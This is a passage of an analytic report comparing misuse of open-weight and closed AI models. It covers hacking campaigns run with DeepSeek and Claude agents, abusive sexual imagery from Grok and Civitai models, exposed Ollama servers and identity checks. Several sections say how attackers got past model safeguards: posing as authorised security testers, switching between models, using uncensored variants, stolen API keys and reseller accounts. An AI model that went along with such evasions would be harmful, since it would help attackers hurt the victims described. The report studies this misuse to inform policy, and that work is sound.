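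The researchers found little disruption. Forum members used AI mainly for spam websites, romance scams and other schemes that were already heavily automated. People who could already program saved some time with it, but beginners got more from ready-made scripts than from AI. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new vulnerability.

Most of those who used AI chose mainstream products. Sellers also advertised chatbots for criminals, but Hughes and colleagues saw no significant evidence that these helped anyone. The apparent developers of one such chatbot wrote that they had built it on GPT-J 6B, an open-weight model, and that anyone could get equal or better results by evading ChatGPT's safeguards.

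From late 2024, members complained that ways of evading the safeguards on mainstream products were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week, although many thought DeepSeek's safeguards were lighter than those of American models. Some turned to open models that they could run offline, where an evasion method keeps working because nobody updates the model. But they found these models much weaker and slower, and running them required powerful hardware. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards add real friction. Their conclusion is a little more persuasive because they are sceptical of many claims about AI risk and did not set out to defend AI companies' safeguards.

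So until the end of 2025, open-weight models were a poor substitute for closed ones for these people. That part of the study is already out of date, because the best open-weight models now trail closed ones in hacking by only a few months.

The study covers only forums that anyone can join, so it leaves out private groups and state agencies. People with a profitable method also have a reason to keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues respond that successful methods have usually been turned into tools and guides sold on these forums, and that they found no such market for AI agents. They did find an active trade in accounts for the main chatbots.

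### State-linked groups and DeepSeek

The attackers in the best-documented cases from 2026 are more capable. The largest case is the DeepSeek campaign, which hit at least 14 countries. CrowdStrike attributes it to Vapor Panda, a group linked to China. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), in the 11 days from 17 October the group attacked more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, telecoms providers and American defence companies.

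CrowdStrike confirmed that the group had been active inside nine organisations. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports a much higher estimate of about 140 break-ins, which includes cases where the firm had only moderate confidence. CrowdStrike also said that the attackers' software could issue more than 1,500 commands an hour, compared with up to 40 for a person at a keyboard. That is strong evidence that agents make attackers faster, but the number of commands doesn't measure how much harm they caused.

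The software, called ARTEX, gives a model tools and divides the work among several agents. Vapor Panda ran it mostly on DeepSeek and also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. It is unclear from the press accounts whether the group ran DeepSeek on its own machines or used DeepSeek's servers, so the case is not yet evidence about published weights.

Without DeepSeek, Vapor Panda might have used a closed model, perhaps with more effort or at a higher price. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that, according to ARTEX's documentation, the software can also connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) mentions another attacker who used ARTEX along with Claude agents against South Korean banks. ARTEX's developer withdrew the code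 in October because of misuse, but copies still circulate, so the software is now as hard to recall as published model weights.

In August 2026, researchers at TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, said in a story carried by NDTV that Chinese state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began handing routine work to AI. The researchers had scripts and logs showing hackers using DeepSeek at several stages of their operations. They could not always identify the model. In an attack on a Taiwanese company's email system, they thought it was probably DeepSeek.

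The doubling has no comparison group. Suppose the groups went from 100 attacks to 210 after adopting AI, while similar groups without AI went from 100 to 170 over the same period. AI would then account for about 40 of the extra attacks, not 110. The groups might also have adopted AI because they were already expanding, or TeamT5 might have become better at detecting them. CrowdStrike's count of attacks by agents, which rose from about 45 in September to 126 partway through October, has similar problems.

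Even if AI caused the whole increase, open weights might not have. TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, attributed DeepSeek's popularity to its ability and very low guardrails. His colleagues also mentioned that it was cheap to run and easy to customise. Only customisation is likely to require the weights, since a hosted service can also be capable, cheap and permissive. TeamT5 had recorded no attack with Kimi K3, a stronger open-weight model, which it believed was too expensive for hackers to run. It had recorded one with a closed model, in which a group called Slime22 used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to move through the systems of a Taiwanese technology company.

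### An agent that used DeepSeek's own service

In 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, obtained the files of a Chinese-speaking hacker after the hacker's AI agent accidentally put them online. The settings show that the agent sent its requests to DeepSeek's own API. The hacker had also set up four other Chinese models, again through a hosted service.

The agent looked for targets, picked known flaws and attempted attacks, and Unit 42 found no sign that it received further instructions. None of the attacks succeeded. Unit 42 argues that the agent failed only narrowly, because its targets happened to have settings that blocked the attacks. All the confirmed damage came from conventional methods, which the hacker used separately to steal data from three organisations and run commands on 11 other systems.

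This comparison may not cleanly separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't. The hacker had given Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, full access to folders used to prepare attacks, and Unit 42 noted that these folders matched some of the successful attacks. No conversations with Codex survived, so nobody can tell whether a closed model contributed to the thefts.

DeepSeek ran the model, so it could have refused the requests or closed the account. The agent's attempts were possible because DeepSeek's safeguards were weak and the hacker had connected the model to tools, not because the weights were open. A ban on publishing weights would not have stopped DeepSeek from offering the same service. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its systems had refused some requests and disabled an account it believes was linked to the campaign.

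DeepSeek's official service worked and cost little, so the hacker had little reason to use another host or run a private copy. The published weights would have made both possible if DeepSeek had banned the hacker. Openness can therefore weaken a host's controls even in a case like this, where it played no part in the attack.

### Four groups that used Claude and DeepSeek

In October 2026, CrowdStrike described four more groups that had carried out attacks between May and August. All four had left the servers running their AI software open to the internet, so investigators could see which models they used. The table combines details from Bot Mutiny's summary of a WIRED report and from kv.by's *ИИ поставил кибератаки на конвейер*.

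| Group | Models | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish and English speakers | Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Broke into at least 15 Argentine health organisations and stole medical records from at least one |
| Chinese speakers | Mainly Claude Opus 4.8, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek Chat | Broke into government systems in Brazil and Colombia |
| Indonesian speakers | Claude, through Claude Code | Broke into several Indonesian government domains, one in Bangladesh and some private companies |
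| Russian speakers | Claude, through Claude Code | Stole data on corporate customers from an American software company |

The Chinese-speaking group sent its requests to Claude through a proxy service in China. How the groups accessed DeepSeek is not public. All four groups got past the safeguards of commercial models, often by claiming that the work was authorised security testing. Keeping Claude's weights private therefore did not prevent these attacks, but it meant Anthropic could ban accounts and change the safeguards.

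NDTV's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Guardrails To Boost Cyberattacks, Says CrowdStrike* adds that the groups almost always used older models, partly to save money, and switched between models to exploit differences in their safeguards. Older models are easier to replace. In AISI's simulated network, the open-weight GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models used against the Argentine health organisations. The group that attacked them could probably have continued with either model, so removing only one might have prevented very little.

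Some of these attackers might also have managed without AI. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said that they used no new techniques and exploited common, preventable weaknesses. The Indonesian-speaking group is the best evidence that AI expanded what an attacker could do. The group had limited security knowledge and relied on 819 sets of instructions for Claude Code taken from public collections, according to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントを攻撃に使う4つの脅威アクターの実態とは。クラウドストライクが解明* (2026). CrowdStrike said, with moderate confidence, that such cases may show agents turning basic break-ins into a commodity.

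This seems to conflict with the Cambridge finding that beginners gained little from AI. Timing may partly explain the difference, because the forum data stop in December 2025, before these attacks. Like the forum beginners, the Indonesian-speaking group also relied on material that other people had prepared. One group's success does not show how many other beginners tried the same thing and failed.

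### What hosts find among their own users

AI companies also publish accounts of misuse that they detect on their own services. In November 2025, Anthropic said that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations that September. Futurism's *You're a Red Teamer, Claude* quotes the company's estimate that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with humans making four to six critical decisions in each campaign. The attackers stole data from four victims, according to KnowTechie. The percentage doesn't measure how much harm AI added, because a state agency without AI might have assigned more people to the same job.

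Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Many of the attackers used Claude through accounts or credentials belonging to others. A French-speaking activist, for example, used stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software, in a month-long campaign. The activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, most of them connected with European politics, and took party donor and membership records. Affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

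Anthropic argues that such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. Its investigators can see how much of the work Claude did, but they have no record of the same attackers working without it. They also point out that some of the most serious break-ins came from operations that a person directed at every step, so more autonomy does not always mean more harm. Attackers in these cases did real damage with a closed model and tool use, but the cases do not show how much of it they could have done with an open-weight model. Anthropic also warns that it chose the cases because they were notable rather than typical.

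The biological cases contain the clearest evidence of substitution. Anthropic describes five research projects that could support weapons development, but does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. In May 2026 its filters blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have altered chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes, in ways that could make it more dangerous. The request came through a platform that gave life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it.

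The platform's developer had already built a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the developer returned within days and then changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models. Investigators observed this substitution directly instead of inferring it. Anthropic does not say whether the other models were open or closed, so the case shows that users can get around one company's refusals, but not that they need open weights to do it.

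The safeguards had mixed effects on the other projects. They restricted a researcher working on bird flu to Anthropic's weakest models, which mostly gave clerical help. But a customer of another reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The application was about orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, and the filters allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Two projects on venoms and toxins also went ahead largely unimpeded, because Anthropic had designed its filters to stop beginners from making known weapons. The company reports no attack or accident from any of the five projects and says they are not evidence of an imminent biological threat.

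RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a commentary from a British defence and security think tank, summarises several cases reported by other companies. In May 2026, Google described criminals who were preparing to attack many targets through a previously unknown software flaw. Google had high confidence that they had developed the attack with help from AI. In July, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted a scam network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment and romance fraud.

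### Terrorist plots

Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 cases in which AI served as an operational assistant in a real plot or attack. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. These figures are more useful than tests of what a chatbot will answer, because they cover real people who tried to use the answers.

These records still establish only that AI was present, not that it helped to cause the deaths linked to these attacks, since an attacker might have used a search engine instead or gone ahead without the information. The totals do not separate open-weight models from closed ones, and investigators can trace hosted conversations more easily than private ones. Court cases also appear months or years after the conduct they describe, so the count provides little evidence about recent open-weight models.

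### Why closed models dominate the records

RUSI judged in September 2026 that most documented criminal activity had used closed-weight models. It did not conclude that open-weight models are safe, and argued that Britain should clarify how its investigatory powers apply to these models before criminals use them routinely.

The judgement fits the published cases. However, the records overrepresent closed models, because hosts can see misuse on their own services but not in privately run copies. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 for policy violations of all kinds, not only attacks, according to its transparency page (Anthropic, 2026).

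Evidence from attackers' own computers can have the same bias. Cisco Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, collected records that hackers had accidentally exposed. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that these hackers mostly used closed models. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* explains that the research used logs left by programs such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. People who use those programs usually use closed models, so their logs will mostly show closed models being used, whichever models other attackers use.

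Part of the difference is probably real. Closed models were clearly better until 2026, and criminals, like other users, prefer better models. The market for criminal AI also supports this. According to the security vendor ThreatDown (2026), most of what is on sale is a mainstream model with its safeguards evaded, resold access to a legitimate service, or a scam that delivers nothing. Custom-trained criminal models are extremely rare.

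Models altered to remove refusals, on the other hand, are easy to find. Alger (2026) reports that ThreatDown counted 6,644 models on Hugging Face with labels such as "uncensored", and that people had downloaded them more than 22 million times in 30 days. These downloads create opportunities for misuse, but few have any known connection to an attack. Most may have been harmless, or some may have led to crimes that nobody traced to a model, so the download count is not a measure of actual misuse.

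Servers that attackers leave open provide a somewhat fairer sample, because finding them does not depend on a host's monitoring, and their files would often reveal a private copy of a model as readily as an account with Anthropic. CrowdStrike's four groups and Unit 42's hacker all left servers open. The four groups mainly used Claude, and the hacker used DeepSeek through DeepSeek's own service. None of the five is confirmed to have had a private copy. This suggests that detection by hosts is not the only reason closed models dominate the records. But five cases are very few, and people careless enough to expose a server may also be less likely to run their own model.

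Attackers who targeted schools and universities in Africa and Latin America may have run their own copy of a model. Help Net Security describes the model as running on the attackers' server, where it planned the attack and issued commands. That description would also fit agent software that ran on the server and sent requests to a model elsewhere, and the article does not name the model. The attackers gained administrator access to a network within three to four days of installing the agent.

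Talos found the closest thing to a direct comparison between models with and without safeguards. A Spanish-speaking hacker spent a long time trying to get a model with safeguards to attack applications on the messaging service Telegram, but it kept refusing. The hacker then switched to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly. In at least one case the agent copied an application's database, which held records of more than 1,300 users. The person and the task stayed the same, so the lack of refusals probably made the difference. Uncensored models are usually altered open-weight ones, but Talos does not name this one or say where it ran. Many other hackers in the collection got past safeguards by claiming to own the systems they were attacking, so this hacker might eventually have found a closed model that complied.

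## Abusive sexual images: comparing open models, closed services and changes in access

AI-made sexual images of real people give clearer evidence about access than hacking or biological weapons do. They are frequent, investigators can count them, and people have made them with both open-weight and closed models. The harm is also direct, because a convincing image can humiliate or frighten the person in it without any further work. When Kapoor and colleagues reviewed the evidence on open models in 2024, the only study that met all six of their criteria was about child abuse images.

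### Two image generators from 2022

In April 2022 OpenAI released DALL-E 2, a closed model that made realistic pictures from written descriptions. Four months later Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, which had broadly similar abilities. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares what followed the two releases.

OpenAI filtered sexual material out of DALL-E 2's training data, blocked explicit requests and celebrities' names, checked the finished images, and suspended suspicious accounts. Some users still obtained sexual images, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 to make sexual images of particular people at scale. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with licence terms it could not enforce and a filter users could switch off. Within months, online communities were sharing versions adapted to make sexual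 images of people who had not consented.

This is close to the comparison a trial of open weights would need, but the weights were not the only difference. Stable Diffusion was trained on web data that contained a substantial amount of sexual material, including child abuse images. If Stability AI had filtered that data and still published the weights, there might have been less abuse.

The later history of video models also suggests that openness is only part of the cause. Kamachee and colleagues searched for versions of ten popular families of open-weight video models on several sites, including Civitai, where people share image and video models, and an archive of its content. Wan 2.x, from the Chinese company Alibaba, accounted for 62 percent of the search results for sexual models on Civitai and the archive and 41 percent of the results for other models. Mochi 1 accounted for 0.7 percent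 of the sexual models and 13.6 percent of the others. Anyone can download either one, so the difference must come from something else, such as training data, quality or ease of adaptation.

These figures cover all sexual content, which Kamachee and colleagues use as a stand-in for images made without consent. They also compare open models only with each other, so they do not show how much less abuse there would have been if all ten had stayed closed.

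### Child abuse imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse imagery online and works to have it removed, has counted AI-made material since 2023. Its page *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives totals for 2024 and 2025. The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports the latest figure, which covers only still images.

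| Period | AI-made still images | AI-made videos |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | Over 4,500 | 3,443 |
| First half of 2026 | 6,310 | Not included |

The figure of about 7,000 is the charity's two-year total of 15,036 minus its 2025 total. Analysts found 40 percent more images in six months of 2026 than in all of 2025, but 2025 was a low year for still images, and the half-year figure is slightly below the total for 2024.

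The size of the increase in 2025 also depends on the measure. Images and videos together rose by about 15 percent, reports containing them rose by 154 percent (from 193 to 491), and videos alone rose about 265-fold. One report can contain a single image or hundreds. The Internet Watch Foundation cautions that its video total depends partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports to them. Its analysts also think some offenders moved from still images to video, which would explain why the image count fell as the video count rose.

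AI-made material is still a small part of reported abuse imagery. The charity confirmed 312,030 reports of abuse imagery in 2025, according to The Independent's *Criminals using AI to create ‘frightening’ number of child sexual abuse videos* (2026), so reports with realistic AI imagery made up about 0.16 percent. The true share is probably higher, because analysts can no longer reliably tell the most realistic AI images from photographs.

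Reports from children provide a check that doesn't depend on where analysts search. Report Remove, a British service, lets people under 18 ask for sexual images of themselves to be taken off the internet. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports in which the child believed at least some of the imagery was fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). The count includes images faked with ordinary photo editing. Children have also only been able to mark an image as fake since 2025, so some of the increase may come from more of them knowing about the option.

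The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) calls open models "the tool of choice" for offenders, who can train them further on abuse imagery. In December 2025 the foundation's analysts found 202 such adapted models on one dark-web forum, some built to reproduce the likeness of identified victims. Casper and colleagues also call modified open-weight models the most common tools for making this material, but they cite the foundation's earlier work, so the two statements are not independent. Both depend heavily on what analysts see in forums, because the files often carry no trace of the model that made them.

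The forums also provide unusually direct evidence about whether offenders would accept hosted models as a substitute for open ones. Analysts saw offenders warning each other not to use hosted models such as Grok Imagine, the image generator from Elon Musk's company xAI, because the company might keep records and trace them. Some forums banned members who tried. For these people, a hosted model is a poor substitute for a private copy, even when it is technically better. But they value open weights largely because nobody monitors their use, so the effect of openness is hard to separate from the effect of anonymity.

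The growth in video is the best evidence that publishing weights led to more of this material. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity, say offenders immediately began using the open-weight video models that several developers published in 2025. The timing is consistent with the models contributing to the growth, and offenders' distrust of hosted services on the forums suggests that many of them would not have used a closed video model. The foundation says only that the new models may have contributed to the rise. To test this, researchers would need to identify the model used to make each video in a random sample and compare the videos' dates with the models' release dates.

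A rule on future releases would come too late for still images, but for video it might have delayed the harm if it had applied before 2025. A requirement to filter training data might have done the same.

### Downloadable models of real people

The best count of tools for depicting adults comes from *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), an Oxford Internet Institute study of model variants on Civitai and Hugging Face. Each variant is an open-weight model that someone has trained further to produce pictures of one particular person.

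The researchers found 34,439 variants on Civitai with the label "Celebrity". People had downloaded them 14.9 million times between November 2022, when the site opened, and the end of 2024. Not all the targets were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The researchers also hand-labelled more than 15,000 variants of two popular model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux. Of the 2,083 that depicted identifiable people, 96 percent depicted women.

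A few people made a large share of the tools. The "Celebrity" models came from 2,804 accounts. About half of these accounts had uploaded only one model each, while one had uploaded 975. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that banning the most active accounts could slow the supply, which would not require restricting the underlying models.

These are counts of tools, not of images, and some of the images made with them may have been innocent. Only 14.5 percent of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", and well under 1 percent had a tag such as "nude". These percentages probably understate the sexual use, because Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to hide the purpose.

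Uploads of "Celebrity" models jumped in August 2024, the month Black Forest Labs released Flux. By December people were uploading almost 2,400 a month. The total rose, so creators were not just switching from Stable Diffusion to Flux and uploading at the same rate as before. But they may have been remaking models of the same people in better quality, which would add files without creating new victims. Counting the different people depicted each month would show whether they were.

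The study also allows a rough comparison between two hosts of the same open models. About 18 percent of the Civitai variants that the researchers labelled by hand depicted real people, compared with 4 percent on Hugging Face. Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people shown, while Civitai let users upload a model of a real person as long as the sample pictures were not sexual. This difference may explain part of the gap. But the two sites attract different users, and Hawkins and colleagues selected the variants differently on each, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the rules.

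### Grok in January 2026

Grok is a closed model that answers requests publicly through an account on the social network X, which xAI owns. In late December 2025, users began asking it to alter photographs of women and children to show them undressed or in sexual poses. Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk posted a joke image of himself that Grok had made. The New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

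Two groups estimated how many of these images were sexual.

| | New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Random sample of 20,000, from 11 days starting on 29 December |
| Method | One AI model found images of women and another judged whether they were sexual; reporters checked a selection | AI-assisted classification, scaled up to 4.6 million images |
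| Who was counted | Women | Men, women and children |
| Sexualised share | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | At least 1.8 million | About 3 million |

The gap between 41 and 65 percent comes mainly from what each group counted; the samples are too large for chance to explain it. The center, a non-profit that studies online abuse, included swimwear and underwear as well as sexual poses, while the newspaper aimed for a conservative figure and counted only women. Both counts include images regardless of whether the person shown was real or had consented, so the number of victims is unknown.

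The center's estimate of more than 23,000 sexualised images of children is based on 101 examples in its sample. Sampling error alone gives a range from about 19,000 to 28,000. The estimate is not comparable with the Internet Watch Foundation's count of 8,029 images and videos for 2025, because those all met the legal definition of child sexual abuse material and many of the Grok images might not.

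Even if all 311,762 images Grok posted in the previous nine days had been sexualised images of women, the increase would still have been about 1.5 million. Some users may have moved to Grok from other tools, and their images would not be a net increase. But the requests came in a burst after a celebrity's post, and people made them in public on a service they were already using, so many had probably never looked for a specialised tool.

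Grok was a closed service, so a ban on open weights would have made no difference to this episode. Hughes and colleagues use it to distinguish harms that require people to adapt a model from harms that people can cause with a product as supplied. They note that Grok's promoters had openly advertised it as allowing sexualised content with very few restrictions. Grok was also free to use and built into a large social network, where it published the results itself. DALL-E 2 was closed too, but its developer had blocked such requests, whereas xAI did not act until the images had spread.

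The offenders on dark-web forums and the users on X were largely different groups. The forum members wanted secrecy, while the X users posted their requests publicly. A rule on open weights might affect forum members but leave most of the X users unaffected. Better safeguards on hosted models would mainly affect the X users.

### What happened when X limited Grok

X restricted the feature twice within a week, which is close to a natural experiment. On 8 January, it limited image creation through Grok's account to people who paid for certain features. On 14 January, it announced that nobody could use the account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. The Independent reported that X also said it would block such images in countries where they are illegal.

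Conger and colleagues report that the paywall significantly reduced the number of images but do not say by how much. After the later limit, Grok mostly ignored requests for the most revealing clothes but still produced images of women in somewhat less revealing ones. Grok's host therefore reduced the harm within days.

It is much less clear how much abuse stopped and how much moved. Neither limit covered Grok's app or website, where users create images in private. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the app reportedly still undressed real people in images after 14 January. Users who moved there would disappear from the public count, making the paywall look more effective than it was. But their images might do less damage if they stayed private, because Grok would no longer publish them under the victim's posts.

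Tools other than Grok were also available. In *Sexualized images on X*, written for the research organisation AlgorithmWatch, Marsh says that the problem on X goes much further than Grok and that X blocked his group's research into it. This makes even the public part of the comparison difficult for outside researchers.

xAI could do better with its own records, because the paywall did not affect everyone. Accounts that already paid before 8 January could go on making images, so they show how much interest was fading anyway. Suppose, as an invented example, that non-paying users made 900 abusive images a day before the paywall and none afterwards, while existing subscribers went from 100 a day to 60. Interest had fallen by 40 percent without any restriction, so non-paying users would have made about 540 images a day if X had done nothing. The paywall therefore stopped 540 a day, not 900. If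 the same users then made 200 a day in the app, the net reduction would be 340.

The calculation has to leave out people who subscribed because of the paywall, since their images would hide some of the natural decline. It also assumes that paying and non-paying users would have lost interest at the same rate. If X applied the blocks in particular countries on a known date, researchers could also compare requests from those countries with requests from similar countries that had no block, and check whether traffic from the blocked countries to other image tools rose.

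### Civitai's ban on models of real people

In May 2025 Civitai banned content depicting real people, closing the gap in its rules that the Oxford study had described. In a headline cited by *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), the technology news site 404 Media called the ban a "major blow" to the trade in such images. This is plausible, since Civitai was by far the largest source of such models in the Oxford data. But those data end in December 2024, five months before the ban, so although they are a good measure of the situation before it, they don't measure its effect.

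There is some sign that users moved. The archive that Kamachee and colleagues searched exists specifically to keep Civitai's models and content available outside the site's moderation. Some people therefore kept access, but we can't tell how many from the archive's existence. Finding an archive takes more effort than typing a name into a popular site, so some casual users may not have bothered.

To measure the ban's effect, researchers could repeat the Oxford count on Civitai, Hugging Face and the archive, and record monthly downloads before and after May 2025. Models of invented people would make a useful comparison group because the same changes in technology and in the site's popularity would have affected them, but the ban didn't cover them. If downloads of models of real people fell across all three sites while downloads in the comparison group held steady, the ban probably reduced access.

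Fewer downloads would still not mean fewer abusive images, because people kept files they already had. The ban should have protected people who became targets after May 2025 more than people for whom models of their likeness had already spread. Researchers could check this by tracking how often new images of each group appeared on forums where people trade such images. If both groups fared the same, users had probably found other ways to make the images. The Internet Watch Foundation has seen newer models produce a convincing likeness without a specially trained variant, so the ban may matter less each year.

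### When a large site closes

Mr. Deepfakes, which shut down in 2025, was one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people. At its peak in 2023 it held 43,000 videos depicting 3,800 people, according to researchers cited by Conger and colleagues. Closing a forum changes where people share images and find instructions, but it doesn't change which models they can use. The shutdown therefore provides little direct evidence about open weights, though it does show how readily this community replaces what it loses.

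*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) comes closest to a proper test of such changes. It applies a method called synthetic control to posts on several large forums from October 2024 to September 2025. The researchers compared each forum section devoted to fake images with a weighted mix of sections on other sexual subjects, chosen so that the mix had followed the same trend before the shock. If a shock reduced activity, activity in the fake-image section should have fallen below that of the mix afterwards. The researchers also ran placebo tests, which check whether the method finds similar "effects" where nothing happened.

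The study concludes that this activity withstood both regulatory and platform shocks. Its comparison is stronger evidence than a before-and-after count, because a general rise or fall in a forum's traffic would appear in the comparison too. The result suggests that pressure on individual sites does not reduce activity much elsewhere.

However, posts are an indirect measure of harm, since one post may contain many images or only a comment. Posts on forums that stay open can show where users went, but not how much activity ended when another forum closed. If 100 people used a forum that closed and 30 of them moved to another, the second forum would grow even though 70 people had stopped. Researchers would need records from the closed forum, or a survey of its former users, to tell this apart from a case in which everyone moved.

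Switching forums is also easier than switching models, because joining a new forum takes minutes while replacing a model may require hardware and skill. But not everyone who wants these images has to make them. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examines a 4chan board called Adult Requests, where some users ask for sexual images of real people and others supply them. Someone who loses access to Grok or Civitai can ask there instead, and one person with a private copy of a model can supply many others.

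## Anonymous access: what identity checks change

The dark-web offenders avoided hosted image generators because they feared being traced, but they kept making images with private copies of image models. An identity check can therefore move AI misuse elsewhere without changing the amount.

Supporters make three claims for identity checks, the simplest being that they deter misuse. To test this, researchers would need to compare how people behave with and without a check, and find out what those who leave the service do next.

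Supporters also claim that checks help investigators trace offenders. A host already has payment details, network addresses and the requests, so the evidence has to show what identity documents add to these records. If investigators could identify 60 of 100 offenders from existing records and 70 when they also had documents, the documents would have helped them identify only 10 more.

The remaining claim is that identity checks let a provider offer dangerous capabilities only to vetted users. This could make the checks worthwhile even if they deterred nobody. Supporting the claim requires evidence that vetted users do useful work that the provider would otherwise refuse to help with, and that few attackers pass the vetting.

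### Exposed servers

Identity checks at AI companies do not affect people who use somebody else's unprotected server. Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models, has no built-in password. It normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet. *Silent Brothers*, a January 2026 study by SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, counted 175,108 exposed Ollama servers in 130 countries. Over 48 percent advertised tool use, and at least 201 had standard prompts that remove the model's restrictions.

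The total covers 293 days of scanning, and 36 percent of the servers appeared only once. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet daily for a year and found 152,137 addresses altogether, but only about 13,000 on an average day. The figure for tool use means only that a model can write instructions for tools. With Ollama, the program that sends the request usually supplies the tools and carries out the instructions, so a stranger who finds the server does not automatically control its owner's files.

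SentinelLABS explains how criminals could use these servers to write spam or phishing messages at the owners' expense, but it documents no case of this, and the scan did not measure harm.

Decoy servers give some idea of what visitors do. Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *OllamaDrama*, ran four imitation Ollama servers for 84 days and recorded 290,887 interactions. About 79 percent were requests for information about the software or the available models. Of roughly 56,000 prompts, most were trivial tests, such as simple arithmetic, and only 19 were harmful requests, such as asking for a methamphetamine recipe. Other visitors attacked the servers themselves, trying to read stored credentials or install software that mines cryptocurrency.

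Visitors also made 501 requests to download models altered to remove their refusals, so there was some interest in unrestricted models. But the decoys had no real model and gave canned answers, so anyone who wanted serious help would probably have left quickly. The count of 19 may therefore understate the demand.

*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a criminal business that finds exposed AI servers, tests them and resells access at discounts of 40 to 60 percent. Cohen and Fogel's decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions in December 2025 and January 2026. Server owners lose money, and buyers get access that no AI company can trace to them. Cohen and Fogel, whose employer sells protection against such attacks, do not report what the buyers did with the access.

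The direct remedy is for owners to require a password. Xu and colleagues point out that cloud and hosting companies run many of these servers and could notify the customers responsible. Neither step requires ordinary users of AI to show identification.

### Banned accounts, resellers and a ban by nationality

Anthropic and OpenAI ask some users for government identification, but their help pages give no figures on how misuse changed afterwards. Anthropic's published totals of banned accounts do not show how many people used them or how many of those people came back.

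Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes evasion in more detail. The company does not sell access to Claude in China. It accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models. The developers used resellers that spread requests across many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. One reseller controlled more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

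Anthropic competes with these companies, and the case concerns copying a model, not using it to attack anyone. Still, it shows that account bans alone do little against an organised reseller. Part of Anthropic's response was to strengthen verification for education, security research and start-up accounts, the routes that resellers exploited most. It has not reported whether this reduced the number of fraudulent accounts.

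The same case weakens the claim that tracing requires identity documents. Anthropic says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers through data attached to their requests, and matched other accounts to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Documents might have added little here, and they might have misled investigators if the resellers had used other people's, just as a stolen account points investigators to its victim.

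Resellers also serve legitimate users. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial access to closed models, attributes part of the demand to academic researchers in countries where the developers do not sell. Regional bans therefore push some legitimate users into the same market as people who have been banned for misuse, which makes the two groups harder to tell apart.

Rules based on nationality can also shut out far more people than they target. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed (Fortune, 2026), and Fable 5 returned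 the next day.

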